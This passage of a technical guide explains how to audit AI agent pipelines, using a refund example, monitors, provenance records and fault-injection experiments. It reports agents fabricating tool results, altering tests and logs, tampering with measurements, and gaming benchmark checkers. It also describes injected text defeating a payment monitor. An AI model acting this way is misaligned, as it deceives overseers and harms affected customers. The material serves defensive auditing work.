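The harness caused most of these cases by accepting a final answer written in the same message as a tool call, without running the call. This happened in 462 of the 469 proprietary-model runs in which no tool call ran. Stopping the model after each call, or rejecting answers that came with an unexecuted call, would prevent much of the problem.

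Gurram also built a monitor that takes about 7 microseconds per run and uses no language model. It withholds the agent's answer after a second tool error, or when the answer contains a number that appears in no tool result. Gurram notes that it can't catch a result invented without a tool call, because there is no tool result to compare with the answer. It also did badly on ordinary mistakes. With GPT-4o mini, it withheld 186 answers, but the same model without the monitor got only 100 of those tasks wrong. Withholding 186 answers at random would have caught about 130 wrong ones. Gurram has withdrawn an earlier claim that the monitor reduced invented results in every model that called tools.

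Checking the log for missing tool results works better. Gurram's separate offline rule flags an answer that reports a tool's result when the log shows that no tool returned anything. A GPT-4.1 mini judge agreed with 96% of these flags, but the rule missed about a third of the cases the judge identified.

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) used a similar check on tasks in which an agent had to collect figures and report a total. A program recalculated the total from the tool results and confirmed that the agent had made every required call. It caught 96% of the failures and raised no false alarms in 63 good runs. A statistical monitor caught 54% of the same failures and raised false alarms in 17% of the good runs. That kind of monitor also needed retraining for each model. One trained on Qwen2.5 had an AUROC of 0.53 on Llama 3.1, and retraining it on Llama's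 own runs raised this to 0.89. The program did not need retraining, but someone has to list the required calls in advance, and the recalculated total is correct only if the tool results are.

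## Auditing a pipeline by tracing each signal to its source

An auditor can judge how far to trust a tool result or any other signal by tracing its provenance, the record of which component produced it and from what inputs. This requires the pipeline's code, documentation and permission settings but no live refunds, so the auditor can do it before running any experiments.

### The procedure

1. List every alert, metric and dashboard figure that people use to judge the agent's work. Beside each one, write the question they use it to answer, such as "Did the shop pay the refund?"
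2. Find the code that computes the figure. Follow its inputs back, past every component that only copies, counts or rewords them, to the component that first produced the value.
3. Write down what that component is and whether it read the world after the action.
4. If it did, write down when it read the world and by what path, including any cache or replica along the way.
5. List every account that can write to any part of that path, including the code and its settings.
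6. Decide whether the signal is a measurement or an echo for the question in step 1. If nobody can find the component that produced the value, write "unknown".

Suppose the shop's dashboard shows "Refund success: 99%". The dashboard divides the number of tickets marked "resolved" by the number of tickets with a refund request. The agent set each "resolved" status in the ticket system after the refund tool returned "Refund issued". The tool produced that text from a 202 response, which the payment service sent before it changed any account. No step in this process checked whether the money moved, so the 99% is an echo when people use it to judge whether the shop paid its refunds.

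When a model or a person produces a value, the auditor also has to ask what information they had seen. A "resolved" ticket status would reflect a measurement if a clerk had checked the bank statement before closing the ticket, but the field's name would not show whether the clerk had done so.

### Eight signals from one refund

The table applies the procedure to the $40 kettle refund. This example assumes that the payment service queues refunds and sends its 202 before paying them, and that the agent can't write to the ledger or the bank's records. The verdicts are for the question "Did the shop pay the refund?"

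| Signal | First produced by | Can the agent write to it? | Verdict | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final message | The agent | Yes | Echo | What did the agent tell the customer? |
| Self-set status | The agent | Yes | Echo | Did the agent mark the ticket as resolved? |
| Agent-written log | The agent | Yes | Echo | What did the agent write down about its work? |
| Tool return value | The refund tool's code | No | Echo | What did the tool tell the agent? |
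| HTTP 202 | The payment service's queue | No | Echo | Did the service accept the request? |
| Harness trace | The harness | No | Echo | Did the harness run the call, and when? |
| Ledger row read by a separate account | The processor's ledger | No | Measurement | Had the processor recorded a settled refund of $40 by the time of the reading? |
| Bank settlement notice | The bank | No | Measurement | Did the money leave the shop's account? |

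Three of the echoes come from components that the agent can't alter, so protecting a signal from the agent doesn't make it a measurement.

Some verdicts depend on the pipeline's design. For example, the tool's return value would be a measurement if it included a total that the payment service read from its ledger after posting the refund. The copied-field rule can help the auditor find fields that only repeat an argument.

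The bank notice may arrive days later, and if it gives only a daily total, it can't show whether that total includes the kettle refund. It also covers only the shop's account, so it doesn't prove that the money reached the customer.

### Signals that share a source

The "resolved" ticket, the log entry, the final message and the successful tool result all come from the same 202 response, so they count as one signal about payment, though a supervisor may take them for four separate confirmations of the refund. In this pipeline, that signal gives no information about whether the refund was paid.

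Copies add nothing even when the source is informative. Suppose the payment service reports an error for 30 of every 50 failed refunds and "success" for everything else, as in the earlier example with a 5% failure rate. Let p be the failure rate and q the chance that a signal misses a failure. If n signals make their mistakes independently and never report a good refund as a failure, then

P(failed | n signals report success) = pqⁿ / (pqⁿ + 1 − p)

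With p = 0.05 and q = 0.4, one "success" lowers the chance of failure to 2.1%. Two independent ones would lower it to 0.8%, and three to 0.3%. But if the agent's log and final message only repeat the service's reply, the chance stays at 2.1% after all three. Treating them as independent would underestimate the risk by a factor of about six.

Two measurements can also share a source. The processor's ledger might mark a refund as settled whenever a notice arrives from the bank. Comparing the ledger with the notices could then reveal that the ledger had lost or duplicated a notice, but not that a notice was wrong. The auditor should therefore group the signals by source and count the groups.

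### How a success rate loses its origin

Each "resolved" status has an author, a time and a ticket number. The dashboard's code reduces a thousand of them to a single percentage, which looks the same whether the agent or the bank supplied the underlying values.

The problem gets worse when a total mixes the two. Suppose the agent marks 99% of refunds as resolved, but the shop has paid only 95%. The shop starts to check a random sample of refunds in the ledger, and its dashboard uses the ledger result where there is one and the agent's status everywhere else. If m is the share of refunds checked, θ the true success rate and s the rate according to the agent's statuses, the dashboard will on average show

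Displayed rate = mθ + (1 − m)s

The dashboard shows 99.0% when the shop checks no refunds, 98.2% when it checks a fifth of them, 96.6% when it checks three-fifths, and 95.0% when it checks them all. The agent's work hasn't changed, but better monitoring makes it look worse. A manager might conclude that the agent has deteriorated, or learn to avoid adding checks.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn against a similar mixture in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works on tracing what agents do and what evidence supports it. Some links in an agent's record come directly from the software, while others are judgments that a person or model made later. The survey recommends scoring the two separately, because a single accuracy figure would combine repeatable checks with opinions.

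Agents' own memories lose information about sources in a similar way. When some agents merge old notes into shorter ones, the merged note can keep a claim but drop the limits on how far to trust its source. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a study that found this in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. Labeling each memory with its source's authority eliminated the resulting unauthorized actions. The study did not test dashboards, but keeping such a label through every step that rewrites or combines the data may help there too.

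An audit needs a sensible rule for combining labels. Shah and Kathrotia point out that if a summary takes the lowest trust level of anything in it, one untrusted item marks the whole summary as untrusted. A dashboard with that rule would soon label almost every total an echo. It's more useful to keep separate totals, such as "190 of 200 checked refunds paid" and "792 of 800 unchecked refunds marked resolved by the agent". Anyone who wants a single success rate can then estimate it from the checked sample.

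### What a provenance record should contain

Wang and colleagues represent an agent's run as a graph. The points are records, such as a tool reply or a claim, and the links are the relations between them. Each link has one of four origins.

| Origin | How the link came to exist | Refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumented | The harness or other running software recorded it | The refund call produced this reply |
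| Inferred | A person or model judged it afterwards | The reply supports the claim that the shop paid |
| Declared | The agent asserted it | The agent cites the reply as proof of payment |
| Derived | A program computed it from the rest of the graph | The reply may have contributed to the final message |

The survey calls declared links the weakest, since a source that an agent cites may not support its claim. But even an instrumented link can lead to an echo. The harness may correctly record that a 202 came from the payment service, even though the service sends the 202 whether or not the payment goes through. An auditor therefore also needs to record which fact the producer read and when, because the four labels don't include this.

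Wang and colleagues also say what a common format for agent records should contain. Besides the calls, replies, messages and links, they list timestamps, the identity of whoever acted, the permissions in force, how far to trust each source, human approvals, changes of state and the checkpoints needed to undo them. Ordinary security practice already covers some of this. According to STIGViewer's *Content of Audit Records*, which reproduces guidance from the US standards agency NIST, an audit record may need to include the outcome of an event and the system's security state afterwards.

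Existing records of agents often lack these entries. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) examined the recorded runs from three safety benchmarks and found that none had real timestamps or structured records of state before and after an action. Explicit approvals appeared in 0 of 6,899 runs in one benchmark, 6 of 483 in another and 2 of 571 in the third. These are research datasets, so a company's own logs may be better.

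The researchers propose recording twelve fields for each event. Some describe the action, such as its time, the tool and the recipient. Others identify the session, the source of the data and any approval. Two more, `state_before` and `state_after`, record the state before and after the action. In the kettle example, `state_before` might record no refunds on order 1182, and `state_after` one settled refund of $40. However, a tool could calculate the `state_after` value from the request, so the auditor would have to trace that field like any other.

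Adding a field also doesn't ensure that anyone can fill it. In the benchmark with no approvals, each run contained a single message from the user, so the user could not approve anything the agent proposed. Kekatos and colleagues compared this with τ-bench, where customers and agents hold longer conversations. They found that the user gave permission before a change in 52.5% of 1,980 τ-bench runs.

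Shah and Kathrotia found that OpenTelemetry's format for AI agents and several similar commercial and open-source tracing tools record times, component roles and call identifiers, but not how far to trust a source, where a merged memory came from or how many times an agent has used an approval. The approval count matters for refunds because an agent that retries after a crash could use one approval to pay twice.

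To test whether the missing fields help, Shah and Kathrotia built a harness component that records them and ran 240 multi-step tasks, half of them with an inserted fault. A monitor that used OpenTelemetry-style records detected 23.3% of the faults and raised false alarms in 35.0% of the clean runs. With the fuller records, it detected 98.3% and raised no false alarms. The exact step that caused the fault could also be identified from the fuller records in 98.3% of the faulty runs. Without the fields that link each output to its inputs, this fell to 48.3%. Recording typically took less than 0.1 milliseconds per event.

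The size of the improvement probably won't carry over to real failures. The researchers designed the fields around the kinds of fault they then inserted, so the test shows that the fields can reveal those faults. It doesn't measure how common the faults are or how many others the fields would miss.

A log can show that the agent read a customer's note before it issued a refund, but even a more detailed log can't show whether the agent would have issued the refund without the note. Wang and colleagues therefore advise an auditor with a limited budget to record whole steps rather than every word, and to spend the rest on ways to replay those steps with one input changed.

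An outside auditor may have no trace to follow. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) examined 24 systems that carry out scientific research and found that 83% had public code, but only 38% had public execution traces or random seeds, which someone else would need to reproduce a run.

### When the agent can write to the evidence

A measurement reflects what happened only if nothing else changes it. If an agent can edit the row that a monitor reads, the row may contain "settled" because the processor paid the refund or because the agent wrote the word. Even an accurate, recent reading doesn't show which. Step 5 of the audit therefore covers everything between the event and the dashboard.

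| Part of the check | Refund example | Who should be able to change it |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The processor's ledger | The processor |
| Sensor | The program that queries the ledger | The monitoring team |
| Test | The rule "exactly one settled refund of $40" | The monitoring team |
| Record | The stored result that the dashboard reads | The query program, which can only add entries |

The agent still has to affect the ledger to issue refunds, but it should do so only by sending requests to the payment service, which adds an entry when money moves. A file export is harder to protect because the agent has to write the file that the monitor checks. The monitor can compare `orders.csv` with the sales database, which the agent can read but not change.

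An agent can spoil a measurement without intending to deceive anyone. For example, a coding agent might believe that a failing test is out of date and change it to match the new code. A pass then shows only that the code agrees with the agent's beliefs, so the auditor should not count it as a measurement of what happened until someone else has reviewed the change.

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) studied the deliberate version of this problem before agents were in wide use. It defined measurement tampering as an AI system manipulating several measurements to make a result look good without achieving it. The paper introduced four sets of text examples, each with several measurements of one outcome. The outcomes were whether a diamond was still in a simulated vault, whether an AI in a story had earned its target profit, whether a text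 met a certain condition, and whether a program was correct.

In the "trusted" part of each dataset, the measurements always matched the truth. The rest included fake positives, where every measurement indicated success but the outcome was bad. A detector had to separate these from real successes without seeing the true answers for the untrusted part during training. The untrusted training examples about the diamond included 8,000 real successes and 2,000 fake ones, so a fifth of the cases where every measurement indicated success were fake. The researchers chose that proportion, but it shows why agreement among measurements is weak evidence if one agent can influence all of them.

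One of the more successful detectors learned from cases where the measurements disagreed, on the theory that tampering often succeeds only in part. It did best on the stories and the text conditions, but still fell well short of a detector trained on the true answers. For the computer programs, simple methods did better than all the new ones. The results for the diamond are unclear because, according to the paper's main text, no method came close to the detector trained on the true answers, but its summary table lists four that did.

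The experiment used small models (350 million to 7 billion parameters), and the researchers inserted the false measurements themselves, so it provides little evidence of how well such detectors would work on current agents. Transluce has since found, in a study of coding sessions, that agents altered tests and logs in real use.

Several papers from 2026 focus on who can write to the evidence rather than on detecting tampering afterwards. Kekatos and colleagues tested a monitor that approved a payment if the recipient had appeared earlier in the agent's record as a known contact. Outsiders could add text to that record, and this defeated the check in 94% to 99% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. The researchers then required the contact to come from the reply to a lookup that the agent had actually made. This stopped all the tested attacks without changing how many bad or harmless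 payments the monitor flagged. The requirement would not help if the service that answered the lookup was compromised.

### Separate credentials, append-only records and independent sources

The monitor should have its own credentials, which let it read the ledger but not change it, and the agent should have no access to those credentials. NIST warns, in a rule reproduced in CSF Tools' *AU-9(4): Access by Subset of Privileged Users*, that privileged users who are being audited may block the audit or change its records, so managing the logs should be a separate privilege. The same reasoning applies equally to agents. An agent with an administrator's account breaks this rule even if its instructions forbid it to touch the logs, and so does an agent that can give itself new permissions.

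Records should also be append-only, so that a program can add entries but not edit or delete them. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) defines this precisely as a rule that the log at any moment must be a prefix of the log at any later moment. A log with entries 41 and 42 can become 41, 42, 43, but not 41, 43. Open Security Architecture lists NIST's options for protecting audit records, which include cryptography and hardware-enforced write-once storage media.

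An append-only log keeps every entry, whether or not it is true. If the agent writes "refund paid", nobody can remove the entry, but it still only repeats the agent's claim. Who writes to the log therefore matters as much as how well the log is protected. In *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026), the recorder sits between the agent's planner and the program that runs its tools, so it records actions correctly even if something has diverted the agent's planning. An entry about the refund's outcome has to come from a component that reads the ledger.

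Keeping the records on another machine also helps to prevent someone who compromises the audited system from compromising its records, according to STIGViewer's *Store on Separate Physical Systems or Components*. But somebody always controls the other machine. Shah and Kathrotia assume that the harness is sound and that the operator won't rewrite the store, and signed receipts depend on a similar assumption about whoever holds the key. A customer or regulator who doesn't trust the shop would need a source outside its control, such as the bank.

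Once the auditor has an independent source, they can compare it with the log in both directions. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) proposes that every observed effect of an agent's run should match exactly one approved and executed action in the audit log, and every such action exactly one effect. Suppose the log lists refunds on orders 1182, 1190 and 1204, and the bank's records show refunds on orders 1182, 1190 and 1128. Comparing totals would reveal no problem, because each list has three refunds. Matching individual refunds shows that the customer with order 1204 has not been refunded and that the refund on order 1128 was never logged. The comparison works only if the two lists have separate origins, because a list of effects copied from the log would always match it.

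## Auditing a pipeline by experiment

Reading a pipeline's code shows where each signal should come from, but it can miss an undocumented cache or a check that never runs. An auditor can find these by making some refunds fail on purpose and recording how each signal responds. The auditor should do this in a test environment, a copy of the pipeline that moves no real money.

### The two-by-two experiment

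The experiment separately varies whether anyone sends the refund request and whether the refund appears in the test ledger. This gives four kinds of trial, called cells.

| Cell | Request | Refund in the ledger | What the auditor does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request and effect | Sent | Present | Lets the refund go through |
| Request only | Sent | Absent | Sends the same request but blocks the refund |
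| Effect only | Not sent | Present | Makes the refund by another route |
| Neither | Not sent | Absent | Leaves the order alone |

Each trial uses a new paid order. The auditor runs the cells in a random sequence so that a slow hour doesn't affect one cell more than the others. The auditor reads every signal at a fixed time after the trial starts, late enough for a normal refund to have reached the ledger.

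To test an API reply, a trace or a read-back, the auditor can use a script to send the same request each time. Testing signals that the agent writes, such as a ticket's status, requires running the real agent. In the two cells without a request, the harness can withhold the refund tool so that the agent can't send a request.

The auditor should also check in the test database that each trial produced the intended state. If a refund that was meant to be blocked goes through, a correct reading of "done" will look like a mistake. Planned faults often fail to occur. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), which tested how agents handle broken tools, two of the four types of fault took effect in only 71% and 74% of their trials, because each depended on the agent calling a particular tool. The study excluded trials in which the fault never occurred, leaving 1,694 of 1,920.

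### Blocking the refund but keeping the acknowledgement

If the payment service queues refunds, the auditor can stop the program that processes the queue. The service will still reply "submitted", but no refund will reach the ledger. If the service posts refunds before replying, the auditor needs a test version of it that skips the ledger entry but still returns the usual reply.

*SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) built a fault of this kind for the airline tasks in τ-bench. When an agent asked to change a reservation, the tool returned `status: success` but left the reservation unchanged. The tool still checked the request as usual, so the reply didn't reveal the fault. An agent could discover it only by fetching the reservation again.

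Models differed greatly in whether they checked the reservation before using the result. GPT-5.6-luna saw the unchanged reservation first in all 29 of its runs and relied on the false success in only one. DeepSeek-V4-Pro never saw it and relied on the false success in all 30. The same closing message can therefore act much like a measurement of what happened with one model and repeat what was requested with another. In a paired test with four models, removing a prompt cue to read the reservation back cut the number of runs with a read-back from 61 of 115 to 18 of 115. Without the cue, every run relied on the false success.

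Some payment companies provide simulated faults for testing. Stripe publishes test card numbers, and a refund to one of them starts with the status `succeeded` and later changes to `failed`. Refunds to another card start as `pending` and then succeed. Refunds to every other test card succeed immediately and stay that way, although real refunds can change status later. If a team uses only those cards, its tests will never include a refund that fails after it is acknowledged.

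An experiment that ends at the test ledger can't show whether the money reached the customer. According to Stripe's *Understanding refund statuses*, even a "Refunded" status doesn't guarantee that it did.

Each kind of block tests only one kind of failure. A read-back that detects a missing refund may still pass a refund for the wrong amount, such as $4, or on the wrong order, so the auditor should test those cases too. The block must also leave the monitor working.

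### Making a refund without a request

To fill the "effect only" cell, a colleague can issue the refund through the payment processor's website, or a script with its own credentials can post it to the test ledger. The refund should be for the same amount and to the same card as the agent's would have been. Neither the agent nor its refund tool sends anything.

This cell shows whether a signal can detect a refund that the agent didn't request. A read-back that searches only for the identifier in the agent's tool result will miss such a refund. That is correct if the shop wants to know whether the agent's own request worked. But if the shop wants to know whether the customer has the $40, it is a fault, because the agent might refund the customer again after a colleague already has.

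### The arithmetic

Let a be the share of trials in which a signal reads "done" when there is both a request and a refund, b the share when there is only a request, c the share when there is only a refund, and d the share when there is neither. The request effect is the average change in the signal when someone sends the request and the ledger stays the same. The world effect is the average change when the refund appears in the ledger and the request stays the same.

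Request effect = [(a − c) + (b − d)] / 2

World effect = [(a − b) + (c − d)] / 2

Suppose the auditor runs 50 trials per cell. The agent marks the ticket as resolved in 50, 46, 2 and 0 trials in the four cells, so the shares are 1.00, 0.92, 0.04 and 0. The request effect is (0.96 + 0.92) / 2 = 0.94, and the world effect is (0.08 + 0.04) / 2 = 0.06. The status almost entirely repeats the request. The small world effect could come from a few trials in which the agent happened to look up the order.

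The read-back returns "done" 50, 3, 48 and 0 times. Its request effect is (0.04 + 0.06) / 2 = 0.05 and its world effect is (0.94 + 0.96) / 2 = 0.95, so it is a good measurement with some errors. A stale cache might explain the three false confirmations, and a slow replica might explain the two missed refunds.

The averages can mislead, as two more signals show.

| Signal | Request and effect | Request only | Effect only | Neither | Request effect | World effect |
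|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket status | 50 | 46 | 2 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Read-back | 50 | 3 | 48 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Ledger total in the tool's reply | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| "Match" from a nightly comparison | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

The tool can't return a ledger total when nobody calls it, so its reply appears to reflect the request as much as the outcome, even though it is right every time someone sends a request. The nightly job prints "match" when the requests agree with the ledger, so its two averages are both zero even though it detects every blocked refund. To answer "Did the refund we requested go through?", the auditor should directly compare the two cells that have a request. The difference a − b is 0.08 for the ticket status, 0.94 for the read-back, and 1.00 for both the tool's reply and the nightly job.

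### How many trials to run

An auditor can detect a pure echo in a few trials. If a signal reads "done" in the first three trials with a blocked refund, the auditor already knows that the signal misses that kind of failure at least some of the time. With 50 trials per cell, the request and world effects in the worked example have a margin of error of about 0.05.

Showing that a signal rarely misses takes far more trials. If it misses a share p of failures, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound on the miss rate:

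p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

By the "rule of three", no misses in 50 trials is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 6%. Lowering that bound to 1% takes about 300 trials without a miss, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000. The rule applies only when there are no misses. The read-back had 3 misses in 50 trials, an observed rate of 6% with a 95% interval of about 1% to 17%.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends the rule for samples larger than 30. It also advises asking how thorough the search was before trusting a count of zero. The same caution applies to monitors. If the software behaves identically each time, fifty repeats of one blocked refund count as a single trial. The bound also covers only the kinds of failure that the auditor included in the test.

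### Echoes in published benchmarks

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Success, Silent Failure*, ran a similar experiment on simulated robots. Robot benchmarks use a program called a success checker to decide whether the robot completed its task. Benchmark designers often test the checker on expert demonstrations, in which the commands and their effects agree. Song and colleagues instead ran the original checker on situations they had built, in which commands and effects might differ.

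In one task, a robot had to place a computer mouse on a stand. The checker tested the mouse's horizontal position and whether the robot had commanded its gripper to open, but not whether the fingers had moved. The researchers had the robot hold the mouse 21 cm above the stand and sent the open command. On the next simulation step, the checker reported success while the gripper still held the mouse. The indicator light at Three Mile Island had the same fault, because it showed whether a valve had been commanded to close rather than whether it had closed.

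Across 142 tasks in three benchmarks, Song and colleagues confirmed 61 defects. In 40, the checker accepted incomplete work, and in 21 it rejected work that satisfied the instruction. Sixteen defects came from reading an indirect signal instead of the physical state. Two people reviewed the images of all 61 and agreed that each was a defect. The researchers then repaired the checkers and rescored existing robot models. Up to 9.1% of a model's verdicts changed, but the models' rankings stayed the same, so the defects distorted the success rates more than the comparisons between models.

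In MedAgentBench, a benchmark that uses simulated medical records, every attempt to change a record falls in the "request only" cell. Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, found that the software returns a success message for each change but never changes a record. The grader then checks the request. The MedAgentBench paper discloses this simplification, but the agent isn't told. The score can therefore measure whether an agent writes correct requests, but not whether it would notice a failed one.

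Bellibatlu and colleagues also tested tools in three other benchmarks by recording the state before and after each call. One phone-company tool in τ²-bench is supposed to add data only to active lines, but a programmer had disabled that check. The tool added 40 GB to a suspended line, created an $80 bill and reported success. When the researchers planted defects, the method missed most of them. In 29 of the 33 misses they scored, it had a rule that covered the defect but never ran a test that triggered it.

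### An agent that does nothing

The simplest control replaces the agent with a program that reads each task, sends a fixed reply and calls no tools. Any success the monitor records for this program needs an explanation.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tested τ-bench with an agent that returned empty replies. It passed 6% of the retail tasks and 38% of the airline tasks, where an agent built on GPT-4o had scored 35%. The benchmark includes requests that the agent should refuse, such as changing a ticket that the airline doesn't allow customers to change. It counted these tasks as passed if the database stayed the same.

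The state check was accurate in those tasks, but it couldn't distinguish an agent that had read the rules and refused from one that had done nothing. Zhu and colleagues found a different fault in WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks. For questions with no valid answer, the benchmark's language-model judge marked an empty reply as correct.

They also tested the opposite extreme, an agent that output all the data it could find. It passed 40% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail ones, because some tasks only required the reply to contain a certain piece of text. Their checklist for benchmark designers now includes reporting the results of such trivial agents. *MultiVerse* (2026), a more recent tool-use benchmark, reports that a do-nothing agent passed 0 of its 397 validation tasks.

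Running trivial or mock agents won't catch every echo. CVE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents attack web applications, tested for one attack by searching the database log for the command `SLEEP`, which makes a database pause. Zhu and colleagues point out that the log could contain the command without the database having run it. An agent could pass by adding the word anywhere in its query, and this inflated performance by 32.5%. The "request only" cell would have exposed the problem, but a do-nothing agent would not, because it sends no query and so would have failed the test.

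For the refund pipeline, the auditor can give the do-nothing agent some tickets that deserve a refund and some that don't. The agent should get no credit for the first group. Its score on the second is the baseline a real agent has to beat.

### A disconnected sensor

A monitor that can't reach the ledger should show "unknown", and the read-back program should record the refund as "not checked". To test this, the auditor revokes the program's password or cuts its network connection, first with a refund in the ledger and then without one.

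A badly designed program may print "no refunds found" when its query fails and returns nothing. If the refund had gone through, the agent might then pay the customer twice. Another program might keep showing the last total it read, so the dashboard would look normal while the connection was down. The auditor should also stop the program entirely, because a dashboard that ignores the age of its data will keep showing yesterday's result.

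As with unchecked refunds, "unknown" results need to stay in the total. Bellibatlu and colleagues built a checking program that returned "untestable" for 96 of the 180 rules it applied to τ²-bench, because its tests never produced a state in which it could judge those rules.

Agents also benefit from being allowed to answer "cannot be determined". In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, agents that received a warning about a suspect tool result still answered wrongly 70.1% of the time. A short prompt that allowed this answer reduced the error rate to 18.2%.

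### A fault in the observation only

An auditor can also let the refund go through and change only the reply that the agent sees, for example from "settled" to "failed". This tests whether the agent checks the ledger or issues the refund again. It does not test whether the monitor can detect a failed refund, since no refund has failed.

Many published tests of agents use faults of this kind, including those that Panthi and Abdelfattah put into tool results. *AgentCheck* (2026) describes a program that sits between an agent and its tools and alters the tools' replies. The five agent configurations it tested passed an average of 86% to 100% of the tests when a tool visibly broke, depending on the fault, but only 42% to 52% when the tool returned bad data. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), 6% to 26% of runs with a tool fault ended with the agent confidently stating a result it had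 never obtained.

Three of the four faults in *SSCBench* also altered only what the agent saw. One moved a trip's return date to before the outbound flight but left the stored reservation correct. The same reply contained both dates, yet the agents relied on the impossible one in all 149 runs that the researchers could assess.

Good results on such tests provide little information about the monitoring around the agent. The tests can still serve as a control, because a read-back should still show "done" when only the agent's copy of the reply changes. If the read-back changes too, its value must come from that reply or from something the agent did in response.

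### Twenty-two silent failures in one system

These experiments test for failures that an auditor has thought of. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a system where nobody had anticipated many of the failures. The system is a personal assistant that has run on a single Mac since March 2026. It carries out about 40 scheduled jobs, uses models from eight providers and sends its results to its owner by chat. At the end of the study it had 4,286 unit tests (tests of individual parts of the code) and 827 further checks on its rules and settings.

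Between April 9 and June 2, Wu documented 22 incidents in which something failed while every automated indicator stayed green. The failures went undetected for between 13 hours and 60 days.

| Cause | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quirk of the operating system | 1 | An old version of the Mac's command shell disabled a watchdog's alarm |
| Wrong assumption in the code | 4 | A program looked for a file in three wrong places and ran without its filter for five days |
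| Error hidden or stripped of its cause | 5 | An exhausted usage quota reached the owner as "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway" |
| Error turned into false content | 4 | A model reported a crisis that had not happened |
| Missed step or blind diagnostic tool | 8 | A new job never ran because nobody had added it to the schedule |

A malformed character in some text from the web led the system to report a crisis that didn't exist. The character caused a request to a language model to fail, and the logging code wrote the error messages into a file meant for research notes. A second model, assigned to find themes in the notes, wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", which the system sent to the owner as a routine digest. A change of a few characters sent the error messages to a separate output and kept them out of the notes.

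In the other three incidents of this type, the false content was harder to notice. After a system alert got into the chat history, a model answered an unrelated question by telling the owner to change the Mac's security settings. A digest announced the public release of a version that existed only in the project's internal notes. When the call to the model failed, a weekly review job filled the review with leftover headings and still wrote `"llm": true` to its status file, because that field recorded only that the call had been requested.

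In one incident, the assistant was silent for 13 hours. The agent happened to save a note that a task was complete in a file called `HEARTBEAT.md`, a name the surrounding software reserved. If that file contained any text, the model was instructed to answer with a short code when nothing needed attention, and the software removed the code before sending each message. The owner therefore received nothing, although every component was working as designed.

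In another case, the system's message gateway was down for nine hours while three alarms failed. A quiet-hours setting blocked the first, the second only wrote a warning to a log, and the third, a restart program, reported success without checking that the gateway was running. Wu concluded that an alarm must not depend on the component it monitors.

In the longest silent failure, backups to an external disk failed for 60 days. Wu tested and rejected six explanations, including file permissions and a physical disconnection. The cause was a macOS security feature that denies scheduled programs access to some disks. The diagnostic tools also ran as scheduled programs, so macOS denied their reads too. They returned empty output, which the system recorded as normal. A disconnected-sensor test would have exposed this, because the tools gave the same output when there was nothing to read and when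 macOS denied the read. They now record a denied read as a separate result.

A person discovered about 70% of the silent failures by noticing something odd in the assistant's output, such as a shallow digest or a missing message. Wu then set aside 30 minutes a week to read the output as a user would, and this continued to find more problems than the automated checks did. A language model that reviewed each day's output also found real problems, but it had two bugs, one of which made it report a complete message as cut off.

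### Breaking the system to test its guards

For months, 67 of the system's rule checks passed without testing anything. Their code was in a field with a different name from the one the checking program read, so the program ran empty code for each check, found no error and recorded a pass. None of the system's indicators showed the fault, and the constant passes looked the same as those of a healthy system.

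Wu found the empty checks through a practice called sabotage validation. Whenever the developers add a guard, they deliberately create the problem it should catch, check that the guard raises an alarm, and then remove the problem. This applies the "request only" cell to the monitor. One new guard raised no alarm, and the investigation led to the other empty checks. The practice also exposed guards that searched the code for a phrase and found it in their own text, as well as tests that used an unrealistic input.

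The developers later ran 16 sabotage scenarios against the whole system, ten based on past incidents and six on suspected blind spots. The first attempt revealed gaps, so the developers added more guards, which then caught all 16.

Wu also found that the rule checks had fully predicted none of the first 15 incidents and given partial warning of two. In 12 cases, nobody had considered a check for that kind of problem. After the developers added new guards, the system could block 13 of the 15 from recurring, though that count seems to include some partial protection. Wu concludes that audits prevent old failures from recurring but rarely predict new ones.

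Writing down a lesson was not enough to prevent a repeat. The developers fixed a missing line of code in one program, and two days later an automated tool introduced the same mistake in eight others. When they turned lessons into automatic scans of the whole codebase, the mistakes had not recurred by the end of the study, though some scans had been running for only a few weeks.

The study is limited to one system on one computer over eight weeks, and Wu doesn't claim that the frequencies apply elsewhere. The 70% figure may reflect an unusually attentive owner. Automated tests scored low partly because Wu counted only failures that had stayed silent, which excluded anything the tests caught immediately. The sample also excludes failures that were still silent in June.

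Wu also classified the incidents with Anthropic's Claude rather than with independent coders. Claude had helped to build the system and its guards, co-written the incident reports and drafted the paper, so it was helping to judge its own work. Wu discloses this and has published the incident reports and code, so others can check the counts. Judgments such as whether an audit "could have caught" an incident are harder to check. The specific cases are probably the most reliable part of the study, and the empty checks and denied reads are instructive even without statistics.

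### When to repeat the audit

An experiment's results apply only to the pipeline as it was on that day. The auditor should rerun all four cells after a change to any part between the refund and the dashboard, such as the refund tool, a cache, a password or the dashboard's query. For any signal the agent writes, a new model or prompt also counts as a change, as the differences between models in *SSCBench* show.

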